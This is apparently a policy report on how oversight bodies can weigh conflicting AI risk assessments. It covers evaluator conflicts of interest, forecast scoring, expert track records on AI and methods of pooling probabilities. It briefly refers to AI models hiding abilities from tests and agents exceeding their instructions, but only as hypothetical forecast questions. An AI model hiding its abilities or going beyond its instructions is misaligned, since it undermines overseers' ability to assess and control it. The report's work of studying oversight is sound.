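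Gyges also criticises METR's finances, estimating that the free model use METR accepts from labs is worth millions of dollars. METR also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. The programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR all along, but admits to having no proof.

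Gyges also thinks METR is too small and too weak. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank with its regulator, Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes.

Neither METR nor Anthropic seems to have replied to Gyges directly, but some of their other statements are relevant to the criticism. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having audited GPT-4 or Claude and said it had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. The post clears METR of overselling its early work, but it does little to support Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors.

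A month after Gyges's post, Anthropic announced terms that address part of the complaint about power. It gave up any right to veto the embedded team's reports and limited redactions to narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Anthropic also set out what it expects of evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

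METR's disputes with Anthropic over the threshold and the misalignment argument are some evidence that METR does not simply defer to the company. They do not show how METR would behave if it disagreed about the main verdict.

METR's size and lack of authority matter a great deal if an official is relying on it to restrain Anthropic. If an oversight body has its own powers and needs information from METR, it matters more whether friendships and funding make METR's reports less accurate.

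Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the whole field in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell. The post also quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest, whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less.

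The rules meant to manage such conflicts have gaps. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, evaluators are asked whether anyone on an evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that this question leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. One member of the team behind METR's November assessment was discussing a job with Anthropic. METR disclosed the talks in the assessment, but the team could still truthfully answer "no" to the AEF-1 question. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous four years as relevant.

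A conflict of interest can also make an evaluator too harsh. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. If Anthropic still holds that stake, Goodfire might have a reason to be hard on OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake but would not forbid the work. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American cardiology associations, which let a panel member with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

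An official should record the direction in which each tie is likely to bias a party's judgment. For example, criticism of a lab is stronger evidence when it comes from an evaluator who hopes to work there, and praise is weaker evidence. When ties create opposing biases, the official should not assume that they cancel out.

### Pressures on regulators

Regulators expect more blame for a disaster than for blocking a harmless model, so a decision to block is weaker evidence of danger than it looks, and a decision to permit is some evidence of safety. But a government that wants investment or fears falling behind another country can press regulators to permit models. Regulators can also come to serve the industry they oversee, which economists call *capture*, for example because officials depend on companies for information or hope to work for them later.

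A regulator that fails to act may look captured by industry when it actually lacks reliable information. Gujarat's regulator gave the audit reports little more than a formal review because it thought they were too inaccurate to use. Yet it penalised plants surprisingly often when it had evidence of violations. An official who sees an AI regulator doing nothing should first find out what evidence it has.

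| Party | Reasons to understate risk | Reasons to overstate risk | Report that is hard to explain by motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Sales, release dates, liability | Rules that hinder competitors, publicity | A warning that delays its own model and leaves competitors free |
| Evaluator | Access, friendships, future jobs | Donations, importance of its work | An alarm that could cost it access, or a finding that its own speciality is a minor risk |
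| Regulator | Investment, political pressure, capture | Blame for a disaster | Permission despite public alarm, or a block that its own government opposes |

### Why a motive does not refute an argument

These discounts apply when an official has to take a party's word, but not in the same way when the official can check the party's argument. For example, METR objected that the most reassuring answer in Anthropic's staff survey covered every probability below 50%. Anyone could confirm this by reading the survey, so the objection would have been just as valid if a competitor had paid for it.

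A party's motives still affect what its argument leaves out. A lab can present five true facts and omit a sixth, so an official who has checked the five should ask the other side what is missing. But the official should not discount the five verified facts because the lab wanted to win.

Dismissing people for their motives would also leave an official with nobody to listen to, since labs sell models, evaluators need donors and regulators fear blame. The official would be tempted to notice motives mainly on the side they already disagreed with.

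Critics of evaluators deserve the same treatment. Gyges and Bak-Coleman may gain from an attention-grabbing post, but an official can check claims of theirs by counting METR's staff and reading the question about employment in AEF-1. So far, though, the only support for Gyges's suspicion about the RAND money is Gyges's word.

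## Checking track records and calibration

A party's incentives suggest which way its assessments might be biased. Its past assessments can show whether they were biased, provided it stated them clearly enough for someone to check. "There is a 20% chance that outside testers will get past this filter by June" is much more useful for this than "The risk is low", which almost nothing that happens later would prove wrong.

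### Scoring a party's forecasts

The usual measure for such statements is the *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here are five invented forecasts that a lab and an evaluator both made:

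| Event | Happened? | Lab | Squared error | Evaluator | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers get past a new model's biological filters within three months | Yes | 20% | 0.64 | 60% | 0.16 |
| A model scores above 80% on a hard coding test by July | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| An AI agent deletes a customer's data this quarter | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.09 |
| The lab's next model needs stronger safeguards | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 80% | 0.04 |
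| A later test finds that the model hid an ability | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.16** | | **0.11** |

The evaluator has the better score, although the lab came closer on three of the five questions. Nearly four-fifths of the lab's total error comes from the question about biological filters. Without that question, the lab would score about 0.05 and the evaluator about 0.10, which would reverse their order. Five forecasts are therefore far too few to rank anyone.

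A party cannot expect to improve its score by reporting probabilities it doesn't believe. Suppose a lab believes an incident has a 30% chance of happening. Its expected squared error is 0.21 if it reports 30%, and 0.25 if it reports 10%. Over many questions, a lab that habitually understates risk will score worse than if it had reported what its staff believed.

Forecasting scores are comparable only when the parties answered the same questions. A lab that forecasts only near-certain events can get a nearly perfect score, and an evaluator that takes on hard questions will look less skilled by comparison.

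### Cooke's classical model

The risk analyst Roger Cooke's *classical model* turns experts' scores into weights. Analysts have used it in nuclear safety, at a volcano observatory on Montserrat and in a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease.

The analyst starts by asking the experts *seed questions* about quantities in their own field whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For AI, one such quantity might be the number of serious incidents a lab's monitors logged last quarter. For each quantity, an expert usually gives low, middle and high estimates, with a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, that the true value lies below them.

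These three numbers create four ranges. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true values should fall below the low number, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the high number. The *calibration score* is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss those shares by at least as much through bad luck:

calibration score = P(χ² > 2N × Σ s ln(s / p))

Here N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true values that fell in each range, p is the share that should have, and χ² is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom.

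An expert could get a good calibration score by giving enormous ranges, so the analyst also calculates an *information score*, which rewards narrow ones:

information score = Σ p ln(p / r)

In this formula, r is the share of all plausible values that each range covers, assuming every plausible value is equally likely. The analyst averages the result over the questions. If the plausible values run from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15, and one who answers 10, 50 and 90 scores 0.04.

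An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, but it drops to zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst sets the cutoff where the combined forecast scores best, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. In this invented example, three experts answered 20 seed questions and the cutoff is 0.05:

| Expert | True values in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Weight |
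|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 8, 7, 3 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 62% |
| B | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.00014 | 2.0 | 0% |
| C | 2, 9, 8, 1 | 0.83 | 0.2 | 38% |

Expert B sounds the most precise, but B's ranges contained only half of the true values when they should have contained 90%. Expert A gets more weight than C because A's ranges are much narrower and still reasonably well calibrated.

Real experts are often poorly calibrated, like B. In 33 professional studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001. At least one expert had an acceptable score in 25 of the studies, so analysts could usually give someone more weight.

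Cooke's weights gave the best combined forecast in 26 of those 33 studies, while equal weights did so in three. That test was easy to pass because analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and score the forecasts. In a harder test, they set the weights with some of the seed questions and scored the forecasts on the rest. The weighted forecasts still beat equal weights on average, although their calibration got worse.

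In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested Cooke's performance weights by leaving out one seed question at a time, and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Defenders of Cooke's method replied that this test is unfair, because leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for that same question. The reply is a good one, but nearly all the data supporting the method comes from people who practise it.

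The choice of seed questions matters too. In an early study, experts' results on general-knowledge questions did not predict their results in their own field. An oversight body also cannot skip these questions and ask the experts whom to trust, because in the few studies where experts rated one another, the better-rated ones tended to perform worse.

Cooke designed his model for panels of experts, but a dispute about an AI model may have only two parties. If a lab and an evaluator were each as likely to score below 0.05 as the experts in those studies, both would get zero weight about half the time. With so few parties, it makes more sense to correct their numbers than to drop them. If half of the true values fall outside a lab's 90% ranges, an official can widen those ranges and keep using the lab's estimates.

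### How forecasters did on AI

The best-documented record comes from a tournament in 2022, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the questions had answers. Four concerned AI, and both groups had thought the actual results unlikely:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
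|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

If these are scored as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters get a Brier score of about 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Both groups would have scored far better by answering 50% every time. But the four results share a cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so they are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones.

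The experts' lead on AI may also come partly from expecting rapid progress in technology generally. That expectation would have made them less accurate on green hydrogen. In the same tournament, experts expected it to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple extrapolation of existing trends.

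Longterm Wiki gives the tournament's median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 as 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. Participants' short-term accuracy does not help us choose between these figures, because its correlations with their long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. The tournament had only 38 questions and participants of similar skill, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected, but the results don't support the idea that good forecasters are reliably more or less worried.

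A different group of 421 mostly junior forecasters did better on benchmarks. In a survey about 2025, they predicted the scores of the best AI models. Three-quarters of them thought that human-level AI had more than a 10% chance of leading to something like extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found their median forecasts nearly exact on two of five tests and fairly close on two others. On the fifth, a cybersecurity test, they expected 62% and the best model scored 82%. They also expected three leading labs to reach $16 billion in annualised revenue, but the total reached $30.4 billion.

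Their forecasts about danger were less impressive. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, a 60% chance that it would raise the level for cybersecurity, and a 65% chance for autonomy. All three increases happened. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, where lower is better, and giving each increase a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

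Some of these forecasters expected labs to avoid publishing alarming results. Epoch AI thinks this contributed to their low forecasts on the cybersecurity test and perhaps on weapons. An oversight body should allow for a party's motives, but doing so can introduce errors if nobody checks how the party has behaved.

### The expert panel since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Several of its forecasts are already out of date. In the launch report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics by 2040. AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. The forecast's squared error is a respectable 0.16, but a weakness of the Brier score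 is that it ignores how early the event came, some 13 years before the deadline.

Shorter-term forecasts have been no more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, soon after its survey closed, AI reached the coding score that panellists had expected for the end of 2030. In April and May 2026, experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos before that survey had finished.

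The most relevant survey for an oversight body ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the experts' probabilities depended heavily on how fast AI advances by 2030:

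| AI-related catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

People who have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would advance should probably give more weight to the right-hand column. Without the assumption about speed, experts gave 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts those figures with Dario Amodei's estimate of 25% for the next few decades.

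In 2022, superforecasters were more sceptical than the experts. On the panel, they now expect human-level AI slightly earlier than the experts do and think a major harm event is more likely. A poor record from 2022 is therefore weaker evidence about superforecasters in 2026 than it would be if they had ignored it.

### What insiders say about their own work

Labs often support claims about their research with staff estimates of how much AI helps. In early 2025 METR tested that kind of judgment in a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one.

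Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster, an error of about 40 percentage points.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In its February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task times by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true improvement is larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some of the keenest AI users.

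So the trial became less reliable just as the tools became more useful, and METR turned partly to surveys. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. People may spend the time AI saves on tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset.

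Respondents also recalled that AI had increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, around the time METR's trial measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people and measured speed rather than value, so the two results do not strictly conflict. But METR found other reasons to doubt the respondents' estimates. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

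A newer design stops participants from choosing their tasks. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make the same piece of AI training software run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on one task, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI.

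The 2025 trial justifies treating numbers like those from Anthropic's 16-person staff survey as opinions that need to be checked against measurements. But an official cannot take 40 points off every staff estimate on the basis of that trial, because the tools have improved enormously since then and the developers in it were working on code they knew unusually well.

### Predictions by labs and their observers

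People who study AI closely have also underestimated its progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was about 2. If AI accounts for 80% of that increase, as METR tentatively thinks, the figure comparable to Greenblatt's is 1.8. His forecast was probably too low, though some ways of analysing the benchmarks put METR's figure as low as 1.1, and Anthropic may be ahead of other labs. Cotra came third of the 421 forecasters in the survey about 2025, but in 2026 she published a post entitled *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

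Lab leaders have more often erred the other way, predicting faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and marked four as missed. The misses included Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

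Only one in five of the predictions the site tracks came true, but it picks the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than most. Marking a prediction "missed" also doesn't show how late it came true. Infobae reported in October 2026, in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, that Amodei's figure had become true at Anthropic. That is about nine months late and much narrower than the original claim, but it is closer than many sceptics expected.

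Forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive will be a bigger test. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) contrasts lab leaders, who have named dates between 2026 and 2029, with the panel's median expert, who says 2050 using a demanding definition. By 2030 an oversight body should have a much better idea which of them to trust about timing.

No lab or evaluator has a scored record of its own risk assessments, and their published verdicts would be hard to score now. METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration at Anthropic. That is useful for judging METR's track record, but the staff did not publish a probability beforehand.

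### No one has a record on catastrophes

Even a complete set of scores would do little to show whose estimates of catastrophic risk are more accurate. Suppose a lab puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% per model and an evaluator puts it at 1%. If the evaluator is right and the risks are independent, there is still a 37% chance that 100 models cause no catastrophe, and the lab would then get the better Brier score. If a catastrophe does happen, the evaluator will get the better score, but too late to help prevent it.

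An oversight body has to rely on questions that events will answer sooner:

- *Capability dates.* When will a model first complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success? The panel's experts say 2030 and its superforecasters 2028.
- *Incident rates.* In how many of every million sessions will a lab's agents exceed their instructions next quarter?
- *Results of later tests.* Will a team with better access, or a new kind of test, find a dangerous ability that the first assessment missed?

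Smaller disasters can also help check calibration, since they should be more common than large ones. The panel's experts think there is a one-in-four chance of a major harm event by 2031.

An outside body should settle forecasting questions wherever possible, because a party that decides the answer can make its own forecast come true. For example, OpenAI sets its own risk levels, so a forecast about them is partly a forecast of OpenAI's policy.

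The evidence that skill at one kind of forecast carries over to others is weak. The tournament found no link between short-term accuracy and views on extinction. In the survey about 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that even the best AI forecasters are good mainly at technical questions. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* was right about chatbots, agents and the cost of training, but wrong about a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided by ideology.

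Research on longer forecasts is slightly more encouraging. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Specialists' advantage can therefore last for decades, but only on some subjects, and it would have been hard to say in advance which ones.

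Forecasts can also be well calibrated on average but biased in particular areas. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

It therefore makes sense to score each party separately on its predictions about a model's aims, abilities and safeguards. A lab that has accurately predicted when models would gain new capabilities deserves more trust about abilities, but not about aims. For aims, the relevant record is how often later tests and incidents contradicted the lab's view of a model's behaviour.

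How much to correct a party's numbers is a matter of judgment. Suppose events to which a lab gave a 10% chance have happened 30% of the time, so its odds were too low by a factor of almost four. An official might apply the whole correction to the lab's estimate on a similar question about safeguards. For the chance that those safeguards fail catastrophically, half the correction on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about two, seems a reasonable compromise. That would turn a lab's 1% into roughly 2%. If a question is unlike any the lab has faced, the official should leave the number alone and trust it less.

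### A record for each party

An oversight body can start by asking every party the same 20 or so questions each year. Smaller sets can easily give misleading results. If a perfectly calibrated party gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, three or more will still happen about 7% of the time.

Descriptions of forecasts need careful wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented forecasts of how panellists would later vote as forecasts of the events themselves. The institute corrected this after a critic pointed it out.

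Every question also needs a simple forecast for comparison, such as the continuation of a trend. AI can now supply a stronger one at little expense. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* supports this for standard kinds of question. Alexander (2026) warns in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how well this success carries over to unusual questions, so AI forecasters have the same gap in their record as human forecasters. A lab's model should not supply the comparison for that lab's own forecasts.

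The entry below uses the first question from the invented Brier example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Party and team | Lab, misuse team |
| Question in full | Will outside testers get past the new model's biological filters between 1 March and 31 May? |
| Who settles it | A government institute |
| Forecast and date | 20%, on 20 February |
| Evidence the party had seen | Internal attack tests up to 15 February |
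| Simple forecast | 50%, because testers got past the filters of two of the last four models |
| Outcome and date | Yes, on 14 April |
| Squared error | Lab 0.64, simple forecast 0.25 |
| Part of the risk argument | Safeguards |
| Party's explanation | Testers used a method that the lab had not tried |
| Change since then | Lab added the method to its internal tests |

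## Combining conflicting assessments into one estimate

After an oversight body corrects each party's estimate for that party's track record, the estimates may still differ. Suppose a lab puts the chance that a model will cause a serious accident within a year at 1%, a regulator at 5% and an evaluator at 20%. If the oversight body needs a single number, for example in a cost-benefit analysis, it has to decide how to combine the three estimates.

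Treating the reports as data would be better in principle, but that requires knowing what each party tends to say about dangerous and safe models. Pooling rules do without this knowledge. Three common ones give very different answers:

| Rule | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Plain average of the probabilities | 8.7% |
| Average of the log-odds | 4.9% |
| Average of the log-odds, pushed away from 50% by a factor of 1.5 | 1.1% |

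### Averaging probabilities or log-odds

The plain average is exactly right if one party is correct and nobody knows which. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $100 million on the lab's estimate, $500 million on the regulator's and $2 billion on the evaluator's. These average $867 million, or 8.7% of $10 billion.

To average log-odds, an official converts each probability to odds, takes the natural logarithms (−4.60, −2.94 and −1.39), averages them and converts back. The result is odds of about 1 to 20, or a probability of 4.9%. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is as large a change as going from 20% to 33%, because both double the odds. This method makes most sense when the parties have seen much the same evidence and each has interpreted it carefully.

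The rules also respond differently to extreme estimates. If the lab said 0.01% instead of 1%, the plain average would barely change, from 8.7% to 8.3%, but the log-odds average would fall from 4.9% to 1.1%. If the lab said zero, the log-odds average would be zero whatever the others said. The plain average is more sensitive to high estimates. If the evaluator said 50% instead of 20%, the plain average would rise to 18.7% and the log-odds average only to 7.5%. The log-odds average is therefore easier to distort for a lab that wants to look safe, and the plain average for an evaluator that wants attention.

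*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that each rule also has an inconsistency. Suppose all three parties consider a new piece of evidence three times as likely if the accident is coming as if it isn't. If they update first and the official then takes the plain average, the result is 19.8%. If the official takes the plain average first and then updates it, the result is 22.2%. Log-odds averaging gives 13.3% in either order.

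But log-odds averages don't add up properly. Suppose a lab gives a 1% chance of a cyber disaster and a 9% chance of a biological one, an evaluator gives 9% and 1%, and only one of the two can happen. Both put the total at 10%, but averaging the log-odds for each disaster separately gives about 3.1% for each, or 6.1% in total. No formula avoids both problems, though some statisticians reply that a pooled number doesn't have to follow the rules for a person's beliefs, because nobody holds it as a belief.

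For decisions about large losses, the plain average seems the better default, because one overconfidently low estimate can't cancel out the higher ones. The log-odds average is more useful for tracking how an estimate should change with new evidence. Reporting both, here roughly 5% and 9%, shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

### Why forecasters push averages toward the extremes

Multiplying the average log-odds by 1.5 moves the estimate further from 50%, which forecasters call *extremizing*. This can help because averaging can underuse the evidence. In Aumann's coin example, two people who saw different tosses land heads would each put the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, so their average would also be 2/3. Given both heads, the right answer would be 3/4. If they had both watched the same toss, 2/3 would be right. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* recommends averaging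 when experts' evidence overlaps heavily, and something closer to adding when it doesn't.

Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing forecasts is underconfident even when every forecaster is well calibrated. The average stays too close to the *base rate*, which is how often such events happen in general. Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average away from the base rate, and it has often improved accuracy on ordinary questions, where forecasters tend to have different pieces of information. But in the mathematical model of *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014), the combined forecast is sometimes already extreme enough, though it needs extremizing more often than not.

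Pushing estimates away from 50% is a problem for rare disasters, because it lowers any estimate that starts below 50%. Three parties could each find alarming evidence and raise their estimates from 0.1% to 5%, and the formula would still turn their shared 5% into 1.2%. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the official should push the estimate up, away from 20%, not down toward zero.

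The corrected formula starts from whatever the parties believed before they looked at their own evidence:

combined log-odds = starting log-odds + factor × (average log-odds − starting log-odds)

A factor of 1 gives the ordinary log-odds average. With three parties, a factor of 3 adds up their evidence in full, which is right if none of it overlaps. Applied to estimates of 1%, 5% and 20%, the formula gives:

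| Shared starting point | Factor of 1.5 | Factor of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3% | 57% |
| 5% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 0.01% |

If all three parties started at 1%, the lab found nothing and the other two found signs of danger. If they instead started at 10%, the lab found strong reassuring evidence and the regulator found some too. The same three reports can therefore justify a combined estimate well above or well below their average, depending on the starting point. An official who doesn't know where the parties started should not extremize.

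*Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2022) estimates the starting point by also asking each forecaster to predict the others' average estimate. Someone with no private evidence should expect that average to be about the same as their own estimate, while someone who has seen alarming evidence should expect the others to be less worried. If forecasters' predictions of the average follow the line "2% plus 0.6 times my own estimate", a forecaster whose own estimate is 5% also predicts an average of 5%, so 5% is the estimated starting point. The method improved calibration in the paper's experiments, but most of the 910 questions had about 80 to 100 respondents. Three parties are too few to fit such a line reliably, and it is simpler to ask them what they believed before seeing their own evidence.

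### How many independent opinions there are

The right factor depends on how far the parties' evidence and mistakes overlap. Statisticians measure this with the effective number of independent experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Here n is the number of experts. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same error. Three experts with a correlation of 0.6 count as 3 / 2.2, or about 1.4, independent experts. Ten would count as about 1.6, and adding more could never bring the count above 1.7.

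AI assessors have several reasons to make the same errors:

- *Shared benchmarks.* If a popular test misses an ability, everyone who relies on that test will miss it too.
- *Staff who move between organisations.* People take their methods and assumptions with them, including their ideas about which threats matter.
- *Evidence supplied by the lab.* METR based its October review of Anthropic's misalignment argument on the company's own internal report, so a factual error in the report could have misled both.

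The effective number also suggests how far to move the average estimate away from the starting point. If the parties' evidence is equally informative and equally correlated, with bell-shaped errors, the factor to use is the effective number itself. With a starting point of 1% and a factor of 1.4, the three estimates combine to about 8%, far below the 57% they would give if the evidence were entirely separate.

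Nobody has measured the correlation between AI assessors, so 0.6 is only a guess. With the same starting point, a correlation of 0.9 would give about 5%, and one of 0.3 about 17%. The right value would be hard to learn from experience, because there are no past cases of AI catastrophe and we might need many. Lin and Chen (2022) proved in *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* that when experts' evidence may overlap in any way, the number of past cases needed to learn a nearly optimal rule for combining their forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of experts. If their evidence is independent given the outcome, the number needed doesn't depend on how many experts there are.

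An official can trace each assessment's sources instead of guessing. *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries* (2025) describes evidence that all the experts share as a hard case for methods that use only their forecasts, and proposes also asking the experts about one another's beliefs. With three parties, a list of who has seen which evidence will usually be enough.

### Weighting the parties

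Equal weights are a sensible default, but the choice can matter more than the pooling rule:

| Weights (lab / regulator / evaluator) | Plain average | Log-odds average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 30 / 10 | 4.1% | 2.2% |
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| Equal | 8.7% | 4.9% |
| 25 / 25 / 50 | 11.5% | 7.1% |
| 10 / 30 / 60 | 13.6% | 10.2% |

Someone who mostly trusts the lab and someone who mostly trusts the evaluator could use the same rule and reach estimates that differ by a factor of three to five. Moving ten percentage points of weight from the lab to the evaluator raises the weighted arithmetic average by 1.9 percentage points.

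The best reason for unequal weights is that two parties share a source. If the regulator relied on data from the lab, an official can split half the weight between the lab and the regulator and give the evaluator the other half, as in the 25 / 25 / 50 row. If the regulator relied on the evaluator instead, the 50 / 25 / 25 row applies. So it is worth finding out where the regulator got its 5% before averaging.

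Cooke's method, which weights parties by their performance on test questions, would also justify giving some parties more weight, but few have answered enough questions. Better access can justify extra weight too, though an official who has already adjusted a party's estimate for poor access should not reduce its weight for the same reason. The weights should be chosen before anyone sees the estimates, because otherwise it is too easy to justify whichever weights give the preferred answer.

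### The "surprisingly popular" method

An average, weighted or not, tends to obscure the view of a minority that knows something the others don't. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find such a minority without knowing anyone's track record. Each person answers the question and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method then picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

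One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be in the minority. As a result, the correct answer, "no", gets more votes than people predicted on average.

Across 490 questions about state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, the method made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals, at 48%, and was only 14% for trivia.

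These questions already had answers, and the results are weaker for future events. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) tested the method on football games, US elections and basketball games. Among all participants in the football study, the method was right 51.4% of the time and a majority vote 53.9%. Among those who did well on a football quiz, it was right 60.2% of the time, against 59.0% for the majority. The gains were similarly small among experts on elections and basketball. In all three studies, statistical forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight did better.

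An oversight body rarely has enough respondents for the "surprisingly popular" method, which picks the answer that gets more votes than respondents predicted on average. The proof that it works assumes infinitely many respondents, although panels of about 12 to 51 people did well in practice. Suppose 40% of assessors would call a dangerous model dangerous, 10% would say so of a safe one, and on average they predict that 25% will vote "dangerous". With three independent assessors, one "dangerous" vote is 33% of the total, which is enough for the method to pick "dangerous". It would therefore label a safe model dangerous 27% of the time and a dangerous model safe 22% of the time. With 30 independent assessors, those error rates would fall to about 1% and 4%.

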